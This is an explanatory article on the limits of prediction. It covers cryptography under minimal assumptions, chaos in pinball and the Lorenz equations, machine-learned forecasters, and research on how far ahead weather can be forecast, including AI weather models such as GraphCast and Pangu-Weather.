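Digital signatures still work in Minicrypt because they can be built from any one-way function. To sign a single bit, the signer picks two secret random numbers and publishes a hash of each. The signer later reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. A forger would have to reverse the hash. Practical schemes extend this idea to long messages and many signatures.

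Strangers in Minicrypt could still agree on a weakly protected secret, using a method Ralph Merkle devised in 1974. One person publishes a million puzzles, each containing a number and a key and taking a million steps to solve. The other person solves one at random and announces its number, and both then use its key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle contains that number and has to solve half a million on average, which takes 500 billion steps. The attacker's work grows only with the square of the users' work, so the users would need about 2^64 steps to make an attack take 2^128.

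AI Frontiers describes what this would mean in practice. Signal users would have to exchange keys in person, for instance by scanning a code on each other's phones. To visit a website, people would need a trusted intermediary to send the same key to their browser and to the site. They might get their first key for reaching the intermediary on a physical card, as mobile phone users already do with SIM cards. The intermediary could read everything, and a government could order it to do so. AI Frontiers suggests dividing each key among, say, five providers in different countries, so that at least three would have to cooperate to reconstruct it.

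### Is public-key encryption the fragile kind?

AI Frontiers suggests that any structure orderly enough for public-key encryption may also be orderly enough to break. It quotes Bruce Schneier, who considered whether aliens could have enough mathematical theory to break all encryption algorithms. He thought public-key encryption might be vulnerable because it is "all number theory". He could not imagine secret-key encryption failing this way, because it is "so much nonlinear muddle" and so easy to make more complex.

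Several failures fit this view. Shor's algorithm breaks both RSA and elliptic curves. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE and Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round of NIST's competition. According to *Beyond LWE*, recovering a key for Rainbow's lowest security level took a laptop 53 hours on average. Theory also supports the contrast. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that the usual methods of proof can't turn an arbitrary one-way function into public-key encryption, so public-key schemes seem to need more than a one-way function.

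But the fact that public-key encryption needs something more doesn't mean that an attacker can always exploit it. Plain learning with errors is the best evidence against a general rule that public-key encryption must fail. It lacks the symmetries that helped Claude attack HAWK, and Anthropic's models found no attack on it better than those already known.

The list of broken schemes is also weaker evidence of a general failure than it looks, because NIST's competition was meant to expose weak schemes, and most breaks, including SIKE's, exploited a feature of one design. All public-key encryption would fail at once only if the problems based on factoring, elliptic curves, lattices, codes and isogenies were all easy to solve. A user who combines schemes from different families is safe as long as one of them remains unbroken.

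Combining schemes helps only if the families can fail independently. The lattice attacks derived from the 3-SAT result are a small warning that they may not, because a discovery about logical formulas led to faster attacks on a family that cryptographers had studied separately. So far, the links between families have produced no practical break. Public-key encryption seems more likely to fail than secret-key encryption, but the evidence suggests that particular schemes would fail, and there is no sign yet of a method that breaks them all.

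Breaking schemes one by one could still make public-key encryption unusable. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that replacing an algorithm across deployed systems takes 10 to 20 years. If AI systems broke another scheme every few years, some important systems would always be running a broken scheme, even if a secure one existed.

### If P equals NP

A proof that P equals NP would place us in Algorithmica, but whether ciphers failed in practice would depend on the exponent and constant in the running time. Suppose a method solved every 3-SAT formula in *n*^*k* steps, and an attacker ran it on a 1,280-variable formula for AES-128, using a million machines that each did a billion steps per second.

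| Exponent *k* | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 × 10^9 | Well under a second |
| 6 | 4 × 10^18 | About 73 minutes |
| 8 | 7 × 10^24 | About 230 years |
| 13 | 2 × 10^40 | Longer than trying every key |

A real translation of AES needs more variables, which would make the attack slower.

The constant factor could matter just as much. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and checks every answer they produce. If P equals NP, this method already finds solutions to satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. But its running time roughly doubles with each extra bit in the length of the shortest fast program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method is about 2^1000 times slower than the program itself.

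A large exponent would also leave designers some room to respond. With *k* = 8, a cipher with ten times as many variables would require about ten times as much computation from its users but multiply the attacker's work by 100 million. Users have a much larger advantage now, because a few extra key bits achieve the same increase. Even the smaller advantage might not last, because later algorithms could lower the exponent. The first polynomial-time test for prime numbers that always gives a correct answer, published in 2002, had an exponent of about 12, and within a few years mathematicians had a version with an exponent of about 6.

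## Pinball and the Lorenz equations

A forecast of a chaotic system can fail because nobody knows the starting state precisely enough, or because the computer doesn't calculate precisely enough. Pinball illustrates the first problem, since simple geometry determines the ball's path once its starting position is known. The Lorenz equations, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, illustrate the second, because a mathematician can choose their starting state exactly.

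### Why the error grows fivefold at each bounce

Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead anyone could predict a simplified game of pinball. The ball moves on a flat, frictionless board between three disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm. The ball loses no speed when it bounces, and it leaves each disk at the angle at which it arrived.

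Suppose two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where it faces in slightly different directions. If the collision is nearly head-on, these directions differ by an angle of *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the two paths separate at an angle of 2*d*/*R*. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, their distance apart is about

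*L* × 2*d*/*R* = (2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

A glancing hit separates the paths even more, so Heninger treats five as the minimum growth per bounce. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 2.4 × 10^8. An initial error the size of an atom, 10^−10 m, has become at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

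| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Size of an atom (0.1 nanometre) | 11.9 |

Making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds only 4.3 bounces to the prediction. To predict eight bounces, a forecaster would have to know the ball's position to within about 50 nanometres. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict better than people at around this range by designing better cameras or more precisely machined parts. But faster computers would not help, because a person could work out the path with a straightedge and compass.

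### The quantum limit on the starting error

Heninger takes the size of an atom as the smallest possible starting error and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the principle allows a much smaller error for an object as heavy as a pinball. It limits how precisely an object's position and momentum can both be fixed, and the same uncertainty in momentum means a smaller uncertainty in velocity for a heavier object.

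Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate the limit for colliding balls. If the ball's sideways position is uncertain by *a*, its sideways velocity must be uncertain by at least *ħ*/(2*ma*), where *m* is the mass and *ħ* is a constant of nature, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. While the ball travels a distance *l* at speed *v*, this adds an uncertainty of *ħl*/(2*mav*) to its position. The total is

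*a* + *ħl*/(2*mav*).

Reducing *a* makes the second term larger, so the total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at *a* = √(*ħl*/(2*mv*)). For a billiard ball that rolls at a metre per second and travels a metre between collisions, Albrecht and Phillips estimate a minimum uncertainty of 5 × 10^−17 m in where two balls meet, which is about two million times smaller than an atom.

For an 80-gram pinball crossing Heninger's 5 cm gap at the same speed, the formula gives an error of about 10^−17 m. If that error grows fivefold at each bounce, it reaches 2 cm after about 22 bounces rather than 12.

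Heninger's growth factor is also too low, and correcting it shortens the forecast. The factor of five counts only the separation that each bounce adds. It omits the distance *d* that already separated the paths, which Albrecht and Phillips include by using 1 + 2*L*/*R*, or six. After the first bounce, the paths are also already diverging when they reach the next disk, which raises the factor to about 6.9 for a ball that bounces straight back and forth between two disks. With this factor, a forecast that starts with an atom-sized error lasts about ten bounces, and one that starts with the quantum minimum lasts about 18.

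A starting error at the quantum limit is ten million times smaller than an atom, yet it extends the forecast by only eight to ten bounces. In practice, other errors would limit the forecast sooner. The disks' atoms vibrate with heat, which adds a new error at every bounce, however well the forecaster knows the ball's starting position.

Calculating the motion with quantum mechanics wouldn't extend the forecast either. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, spreads out at the same rate as the ordinary error. After enough bounces, the wave function covers almost the whole board. A superintelligence could calculate all the probabilities correctly and still not know where the ball would be.

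Ordinary billiards becomes unpredictable sooner than Heninger's pinball because the balls travel much further between collisions relative to their size. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that the error grows about seventyfold with each collision, so after eight collisions quantum uncertainty determines which ball is hit next. For molecules of air or water, this happens after one collision.

### Objections to the pinball argument

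Heninger's board has no slope, no friction and no bumpers that kick the ball, and Heninger argues that a real machine must be even harder to predict because it is more complicated. That is plausible for the bumpers, but some parts of a real board make the ball's path easier to predict. For example, a ramp guides balls that enter at slightly different angles to the same exit.

Critics have mostly accepted the geometry but rejected Heninger's conclusion that chaos limits the skill of any player, however intelligent. Their main reply is that a good player steers the ball instead of predicting it. Heninger concedes that professionals score well by catching the ball with the flippers and avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. Critics also object that the argument about skill doesn't depend on the limit being 12 bounces, since Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion from a limit of 120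 or 1,200.

The objection is fair about skill, but the number matters for forecasting. Someone who could predict 1,200 bounces could describe long stretches of a game before they happened. The limit also applies to each forecast separately. A forecaster could use a camera to measure the ball again after every bounce and make a new forecast each time, which would always show several bounces ahead but never the whole game.

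### Computing the Lorenz equations with thousands of digits

Lorenz wanted a very simple model of a fluid heated from below, such as air above warm ground. His three equations are

- d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)
- d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*
- d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

Here *x* describes how fast the fluid circulates, while *y* and *z* describe differences in temperature. The state circles around one of two points, then switches to the other at irregular times. The system's Lyapunov exponent λ is about 0.906, so errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.1 units of time.

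A mathematician can start the equations at exactly *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and *z* = 0, which leaves no measurement error. But a computer has to round its results. If it keeps *N* digits, it makes errors of around 10^−*N*. With this as the starting error and a tolerated error of about 1, the formula for the prediction horizon shows that computing as far as *T* takes about

*N* = λ*T* / ln 10

digits. For *T* = 10,000 this comes to about 3,900. Each additional digit extends the forecast by roughly 2.5 units of time.

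*Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system* (Kehlet and Logg, 2013) confirmed this rate by tracking how errors grow up to *T* = 1,000. With ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, the computed solution stays accurate until about *T* = 40, and using 420 digits extends this to just past *T* = 1,000. Lorenz had about six digits and published solutions up to *T* = 60, but Kehlet and Logg estimate that they could have been accurate only until about *T* = 25.

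Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, computed a solution up to *T* = 10,000. They kept 4,180 digits, slightly more than the formula requires, and used 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer for a little over nine days. A second run with 4,515 digits confirmed the result.

Liao and Wang needed a suitable algorithm as well as enough digits. A computer solves the equations in small time steps, and each step adds a small error even before rounding. With a common textbook method, halving the step size reduces the total error only about sixteenfold, so keeping the error hundreds of decimal places out requires extremely small steps. Liao and Wang quote an estimate that this method would take 3 × 10^160 years to reach even *T* = 1,000. They instead used a Taylor series, an old technique that approximates each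 step with a polynomial. With 3,500 terms, steps of 0.01 were accurate enough.

Later work reduced the computing time further. Qin and Liao (2023), in *A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos*, observed that a rounding error made late in the run has less time to grow. Their program therefore starts with about 4,300 digits and drops to about 200 near the end, and it also adjusts the step length. The run took 37 hours, although part of the saving may have come from a different supercomputer.

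To forecast twice as far, the computer needs twice as many steps, digits and terms. Calculating the terms takes about four times as much arithmetic per step, and each multiplication takes two to four times as long. The whole computation therefore takes 16 to 32 times as long. A million times as much computing power would extend the forecast from 10,000 units to between 160,000 and 320,000, and a better algorithm might extend it further.

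Predicting 24 bounces, twice Heninger's 12, would require a starting error of about 5 × 10^−19 m, which is below the quantum minimum.

### The equations and a real fluid

Forecasting a real fluid would still require measuring it. Liao and Wang calculate that random molecular motion makes the temperature of a cube of air ten kilometres on a side fluctuate by about one part in 10^19. No instrument can measure the temperature to 4,000 digits, because it isn't defined that precisely.

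Liao and Wang solved the equations from three starting states whose *z* values differed by 10^−20. They used 1,000 digits, so rounding did not affect the comparison. The solutions agreed until about *T* = 51 and then separated. Even if a real fluid obeyed the Lorenz equations perfectly, a forecast of its exact state would fail at about that time, although the mathematical solution can be computed 200 times further.

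The statistics of the motion are much less sensitive to small errors than its exact path. *Accuracy of neural networks for the simulation of chaotic dynamics* (2020) compared Lorenz solutions at three levels of precision. The solutions soon separated, but their long-run patterns were nearly the same. But Qin and Liao describe some chaotic systems in which a tiny disturbance changes even the statistics, which they call ultra-chaos.

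### What machine learning achieves

A machine-learning forecaster usually isn't given the equations and has to learn the motion from recorded data. Researchers often test such methods on the Lorenz equations and report the results in Lyapunov times.

One popular method, reservoir computing, feeds the data into a large network whose internal connections are random and never change, and trains only the final layer. The network then forecasts by taking each prediction as its next input. A well-known version that Jaideep Pathak and colleagues published in 2018 stays close to the true solution for about six Lyapunov times, according to the comparison in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025). The best later versions reach 13 Lyapunov times.

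Results also depend on the set-up. In *A Meta-learning Approach to Reservoir Computing* (2021), ordinary reservoir computers trained on 5,000 points forecast only about 2.9 Lyapunov times ahead on average. The paper's own method learned from 100 similar systems, then forecast a new one for 1.1 Lyapunov times after observing it for less than about a tenth of that time.

Schötz and Boers found that a much simpler method works far better. It uses least squares, a 19th-century technique, to fit a polynomial that calculates the state a short time later from the present state, then applies the polynomial repeatedly. The main difficulty is that small rounding errors can ruin the fit when the polynomial has hundreds of terms, so they calculated with more than 150 digits.

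| Method | Training points | Precision of the data | Horizon in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues' reservoir computer | 1,000 | Noise-free | 6 |
| Best earlier reservoir computers | 50,000 | Noise-free | 13 |
| Schötz and Boers' polynomial | 16,000 | Noise-free, about 16 digits | 36 |
| Schötz and Boers' polynomial | 33,000 | Noise-free, over 150 digits | 105 |
| Conventional solver that knows the equations | None | Start rounded to about 16 digits | 35 |

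With 16-digit data, the polynomial forecasts about as well as a solver that uses the equations themselves and starts from the same rounded numbers. In one example, a polynomial fitted to data spanning 14.5 Lyapunov times forecast about 32 Lyapunov times ahead.

A version that uses only ordinary 64-bit arithmetic reaches 21 Lyapunov times. Schötz and Boers remark that the tools for it had been available for nearly two decades. Researchers had meanwhile built more elaborate methods that performed worse. A superintelligence might find overlooked methods like this much sooner than people do.

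The long horizons depend on data without noise. Schötz and Boers count a forecast as valid until its error reaches half the system's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the state normally varies. If the starting error is 1 percent of the standard deviation, the forecast stays valid for about ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9 Lyapunov times. A starting error of 0.01 percent extends this to about 8.5. In their tests with noisy data, the polynomial did only as well as a solver starting from the same noisy state.

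The method also becomes impractical for systems with many variables. Schötz and Boers tested it on systems with up to nine. A polynomial of degree eight in nine variables has 24,310 terms, but one in 100 variables has about 350 billion. A forecaster would need a different kind of model, or some knowledge of which variables affect each other.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained models learn from many time series in advance, so they can forecast a new system from a short sample without further training. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) tested general-purpose models of this kind on 135 chaotic systems. They were competitive with models trained specially for each system, particularly when data were scarce. The largest models also roughly reproduced the shape and statistics of the motion after their exact forecasts had failed.

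A simple strategy called context parroting is part of the explanation. The model finds an earlier stretch of the sample that resembles the latest one and copies what came next, so the closeness of the match limits the accuracy of the forecast. States of the Lorenz system lie close to a two-dimensional surface, so among 10,000 recorded states the nearest match is typically about 1 percent of the surface's width away. The formula used for noise implies that a forecast copied from that match works for roughly four Lyapunov times. Reaching eight would require about 100 million recorded states.

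In 2025 Jeffrey Lai, Anthony Bao and William Gilpin trained a model called Panda entirely on data from about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems, and it could forecast systems that were not in its training data. Training on so many systems can help a model infer the rules of a new one from little data, but the model still can't determine the new system's present state more precisely than the data allow.

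A forecaster can estimate the starting state more accurately by combining several noisy measurements. Averaging 100 recent measurements reduces random noise about tenfold, which extends the forecast by ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times. Much older measurements help less because their errors have grown.

Learned models are therefore most useful when nobody knows the equations, or when they take so long to solve that a fast approximation is worth having. But even a perfect learned model can predict only as far ahead as the true equations can from the same starting information.

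### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Some simple systems are unpredictable for a reason other than chaos. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a simple moving system can carry out any computation, and that no algorithm can answer every question about its future.

Moore's result builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could do this. Someone could then write a new program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Either way the answer is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

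A moving object can act as a computer if the digits of its position serve as the memory. For example, the position 0.0110 stores 0, 1, 1 and 0. In Moore's approach, the motion shifts all the digits by one place to bring up the next one, and changes a digit when the program requires it. Asking whether the object will ever reach a certain region is then the same as asking whether the program will ever stop.

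Moore suggested that a ball bouncing in three dimensions could compute in this way, but thought that simpler systems might not be able to. Miranda and Ramos prove in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls is enough. Parabolic walls move the computation from one digit to the next, and walls with a special wavy shape read and change the digits. No algorithm can decide, for every such table and starting position, whether the ball will reach a given place or whether its path will repeat.

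A forecaster who knew the exact starting state of a chaotic system could predict it to any chosen date, given enough computing. Likewise, a computer can follow the ball on Miranda and Ramos's table for a million bounces or a billion. But if the ball hasn't reached the region by then, it may still do so later, and no general method can determine whether it will. This limit applies to a superintelligence even with perfect measurements and unlimited time, though it could still find the answer in many particular cases.

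The result has little bearing on real billiards or pinball because it requires exact positions and walls with infinitely many ripples, whereas real walls are made of atoms. The quantum minimum leaves only about 15 meaningful digits in the position of a pinball between two disks, far too little memory to run every possible program.

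## The weather

In the Lorenz equations, errors grow at one average rate, so each extra digit of precision in the starting state extends the forecast by the same amount. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from storms thousands of kilometres across to gusts of a few metres, and errors grow much faster in the small ones. Better measurement may therefore extend weather forecasts only up to a certain limit.

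### Lorenz's argument about small eddies

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that two states of a fluid with motion at many scales will, within a fixed time, become as different as two states picked at random, however small the initial difference. Even if the fluid obeys exact rules, an observer with imperfect instruments couldn't tell it from one that behaves partly by chance.

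Suppose a network of weather stations detects every eddy (a swirl of air) at least 1,000 km across and nothing smaller. Undetected eddies of 500 km soon disturb the larger ones and spoil the forecast. If the stations are closer together, they also detect the 500 km eddies, and the forecast of those goes wrong only after still smaller eddies have disturbed them. But small eddies change faster than large ones, so each halving of the smallest detectable size extends the forecast by less than the previous halving did.

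In the kind of turbulence that Andrei Kolmogorov described in 1941, the speed of the air in an eddy grows as the cube root of the eddy's size. The time an eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by this speed, so it grows as the size to the power 2/3. Halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If a forecast based only on the 1,000 km eddies lasts five days, a value chosen for illustration, then knowing every smaller eddy as well would extend it to

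5 + 5 × 0.63 + 5 × 0.63² + 5 × 0.63³ + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. If errors grew at the same rate at every size, each halving would add another five days and there would be no limit.

| Smallest eddies known at the start | Horizon when small eddies change faster | Horizon when all eddies change at one rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5.0 days | 5 days |
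| 500 km | 8.1 days | 10 days |
| 250 km | 10.1 days | 15 days |
| 125 km | 11.4 days | 20 days |
| About 1 km | 13.4 days | 55 days |
| About 1 m | 13.5 days | 105 days |

Lorenz's own calculation gave a limit of slightly over two weeks. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz meant this absolute limit when he spoke of the butterfly effect, and that people wrongly use the phrase for the ordinary sensitivity to initial conditions of simple chaotic systems.

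The sum is finite only because the speed of the air falls slowly as eddies get smaller. If the speed fell in proportion to size, eddies of every size would take the same time to turn over, as in the right-hand column. The atmosphere behaves in both ways, depending on scale. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) starts from the observed distribution of energy, which is close to the one-rate case for large weather systems and close to Kolmogorov's for smaller motions. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) puts the change between the two at about 400 km. Better measurements should therefore extend forecasts steadily at first, but the gains should shrink once the remaining errors are mostly in the smaller motions.

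According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he took his equations from two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution that doesn't match them. The model also leaves out friction and the process that creates large storms, so it is more useful for illustrating the idea of a predictability limit than for measuring it.

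Later simulations suggest that thunderstorms make the limit finite. *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* compares simulated storm systems with and without moist convection, the rising of warm, damp air that produces thunderstorms. In dry air, more accurate starting conditions always gave a longer forecast. With strong moist convection, errors spread so quickly from small to large scales that reducing the starting error helped less and less.

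### Practical and intrinsic limits

The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather with today's observations and models. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict it if both were almost perfect. Lorenz (1982) pointed out that the atmosphere never quite repeats itself, which shows that it is unstable but not how soon forecasts must fail. To measure that, researchers run a model twice from slightly different starting states and treat one run as the real weather. The other run represents a forecast made with a perfect model and a slightly wrong starting state.

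Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, ran a global atmospheric model twice from almost identical starting conditions. The model's points were about 4 km apart, close enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. For the first two days, the difference between the runs grew mainly through thunderstorms and other small-scale processes. After that, it grew more slowly, along with the large storm systems of the middle latitudes. Judt estimated that the lower atmosphere as a whole is predictable for at most two to three weeks. A follow-up study, *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions*, found that the tropics stay predictable for longer than the middle latitudes and polar regions.

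In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues studied how far ahead weather can be predicted, using two of the most detailed global models then available. In the 9 km model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), they cut the uncertainty in the starting state to a tenth of its usual value. In a 3 km American model, they ran simulations from nearly identical starting states. Zhang told Penn State that the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes was about two weeks on average, four or five days beyond the reach of forecasts at the time.

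Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the methods of Zhang's group, which defended them in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). A separate experiment by Selz, Riemer and Craig, described in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* (2022), later reached a similar figure. They took 12 real weather situations spread over a year and reduced ECMWF's estimate of the starting uncertainty in steps, down to 0.1 percent of its present value. At each step they made five 31-day runs with different random numbers for the thunderstorms, which their 40 km model couldn't simulate directly.

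| Experiment | Spacing of the model's points | Starting error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judt | 4 km | Almost none | Limit of 2–3 weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 km and 3 km | A tenth of today's, and almost none | Up to 5 days beyond today's forecasts |
| Selz and colleagues | 40 km | 100, 50, 20, 10 and 0.1 percent of today's | 4–5 days beyond today's forecasts |

In the third experiment, reducing the error to a tenth produced nearly all of the four-to-five-day gain, and reducing it by another factor of 100 added little. If small errors grew at the same rate as larger ones, the second reduction would have added another eight to ten days. The result is direct evidence, at least within the model, of the diminishing returns that Lorenz predicted.

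The three experiments agree, but they are not fully independent, because each treats a computer model as the real atmosphere. Nobody can rerun the actual weather with one gust changed. If the models exaggerate how strongly thunderstorms disturb the larger flow, all three estimates are too short.

### How far forecasts reached in 2026

Meteorologists usually score forecasts by the pattern of air pressure about five and a half kilometres up, which steers much of the weather below. They subtract the normal values for the date from both the forecast and the outcome, then calculate how closely the two patterns match. A perfect match scores 1, and a forecast stops being useful when its score falls below 0.6.

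Physics-based models calculate the motion of the air from equations. AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A typical AI model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model published in 2023, scored above 0.6 for 9.3 days. Forecasts from a similar model of their own did so for 9.1 days. In 2019, Penn State said physics-based forecasts were reliable for nine to ten days. These figures come from different tests, so they can't show which kind of model is more accurate. According to Chen and colleagues, AI models have beaten the best physics-based ones in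 direct comparisons up to about ten days ahead, and they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster once trained.

Weather services have begun to use AI models routinely. ECMWF has one called AIFS, and *AICON* (2026) describes another operational global model. These models run fast, so they can easily produce an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows how likely each outcome is. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest AI systems rival physics-based ones at forecasting these probabilities up to about a month ahead. Knowing there is a 60 percent chance of a wetter week than usual can be useful even when the week is too far ahead to predict which day it will rain.

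The success of these models overturned an earlier argument that forecasting from past data alone was hopeless. One estimate was that a forecaster would need about 10^30 years of records, but it assumed the forecaster would rely on context parroting, which means copying what followed the most similar day on record. A neural network needs far less data because it learns general rules for how weather changes, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that it can apply what it learned in one region to another.

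AI weather models can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, because their training data contains nothing similar. They also depend on physics-based models for that data and, in most cases, for the starting state of each forecast.

### Starting states that work for a month

The strongest evidence that the limit lies beyond two weeks comes from Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They looked for a starting state that would let GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, follow the real weather for much longer than usual.

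Researchers started with the reanalysis for a given date, ran GraphCast forward, and compared the forecast with the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the error. They adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, ran the model again, and repeated the process, first fitting two days of weather and then longer periods.

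They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, fitting 14 days of weather each time. The error at day ten fell by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. In 61 cases they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day five, and their scores stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting states were no larger than the typical errors in such data.

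However, the method can't produce a forecast, because finding the right starting state for 1 June requires the weather for the rest of June. Chaos magnifies tiny differences, so the later weather reveals details of the starting state that no instrument recorded. Similarly, someone can work out where a pinball started to within the width of an atom, but only after watching it bounce 12 times.

Weather services already estimate the present state of the atmosphere by fitting a model to observations from the past few days. But old observations soon lose their value, because errors in the state estimated from them grow before the forecast begins. A typical forecast draws on only four or five days of data.

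Even so, the experiment might show that small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly. Vonich and Hakim argue that if errors in small motions ruined every forecast after two weeks, a model without those motions should not be able to track the real weather for a month from any starting state. Their adjustments were also physically plausible. They strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other studies suggest the reanalysis underestimates.

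The adjusted starting states may instead compensate for faults in GraphCast. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved by at most 21 percent, on day four, when GraphCast's improved by 62 percent. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only part of the adjusted data, but much of the gain seems to be specific to GraphCast.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) strengthens this doubt. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted the model instead, separately for each of 36 dates. Changing 90,112 numbers, equal to about a quarter of a percent of GraphCast's size, reduced the error at day ten by 86 percent. Adjusting the 10.8 million numbers in the starting state had reduced it by about as much. A better fit therefore can't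 show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

They then adjusted both together but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states reduced Pangu-Weather's average error over ten days by 21 percent, compared with 14 percent without this rule. In GraphCast, the benefit from the starting states alone fell from 79 percent to 31 percent, so most of the earlier improvement was not a correction that both models could use.

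When Vonich and Hakim adjusted the model differently for each day, the fit became even closer. This made them less certain that their earlier result showed a longer intrinsic limit, because they can't distinguish real corrections to the model from overfitting to the details of one particular month. The 27.5 days therefore show how closely a flexible model can match past weather, and are weak evidence about the atmosphere itself.

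### The missing butterfly effect

Another reason AI models are poor tools for measuring the limit is that very small differences in the starting state grow too slowly in them. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather pairs of starting states that differed by smaller and smaller amounts. In a physics-based model, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two and begin to catch up with the larger ones. In Pangu-Weather, differences of every size grew at about the same steady rate. In such a model, better measurements would extend the forecast indefinitely, as in the right-hand column of the first table.

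GraphCast behaves similarly. When Vonich and Hakim started it from nearly identical states, the error declined at first and then doubled about once a day, with no early burst of growth. This weakens their experiment, because a forecast can more easily track the weather for a month in a model that lacks the rapid early error growth that is supposed to prevent it. They suggest that the models may be right and that this growth may matter less than meteorologists believe.

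Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing error growth to training data that leave out fast, small motions. They trained networks on a simple artificial atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on the full data showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. A network trained on coarse data apparently learns the average influence of the small motions but not their tendency to magnify errors.

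Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It has four separate networks, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. The 24-hour network's forecasts are useful for 9.3 days, but it shows no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network, run repeatedly, shows growth that resembles the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial atmosphere, since the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one. It also produces more small-scale motion than its training data contain.

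AI models designed to produce ensembles do somewhat better. Chen and colleagues tested four of them on one day in June 2021, when strong thunderstorms were developing over North America. The spread between forecasts grew realistically for large weather systems. At scales of about 400 km, three models began with as much spread as the atmosphere allows, so the spread couldn't grow rapidly. The fourth began with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread, and its spread didn't grow as expected.

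An AI model can forecast large weather systems well without showing how tiny errors grow in the real atmosphere. Until someone trains models on data that include individual thunderstorms, physics-based experiments remain the better guide to the intrinsic limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. However, no one has checked those experiments against the real atmosphere with such tiny errors.

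### Seasons, El Niño and climate

Some features of the weather can be predicted much further ahead than its daily details, because they depend on things that change slowly. The ocean stores far more heat than the air and releases it over months. Snow cover and soil moisture also influence the air above them for weeks.

The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific's surface that returns every two to seven years. It shifts rainfall across the tropics and affects temperatures on several continents. Warm water builds up below the surface beforehand, so forecasters who measure it can often predict an El Niño several months ahead. Forecasts made before the northern spring are less reliable, because a burst of wind can then determine whether the event develops.

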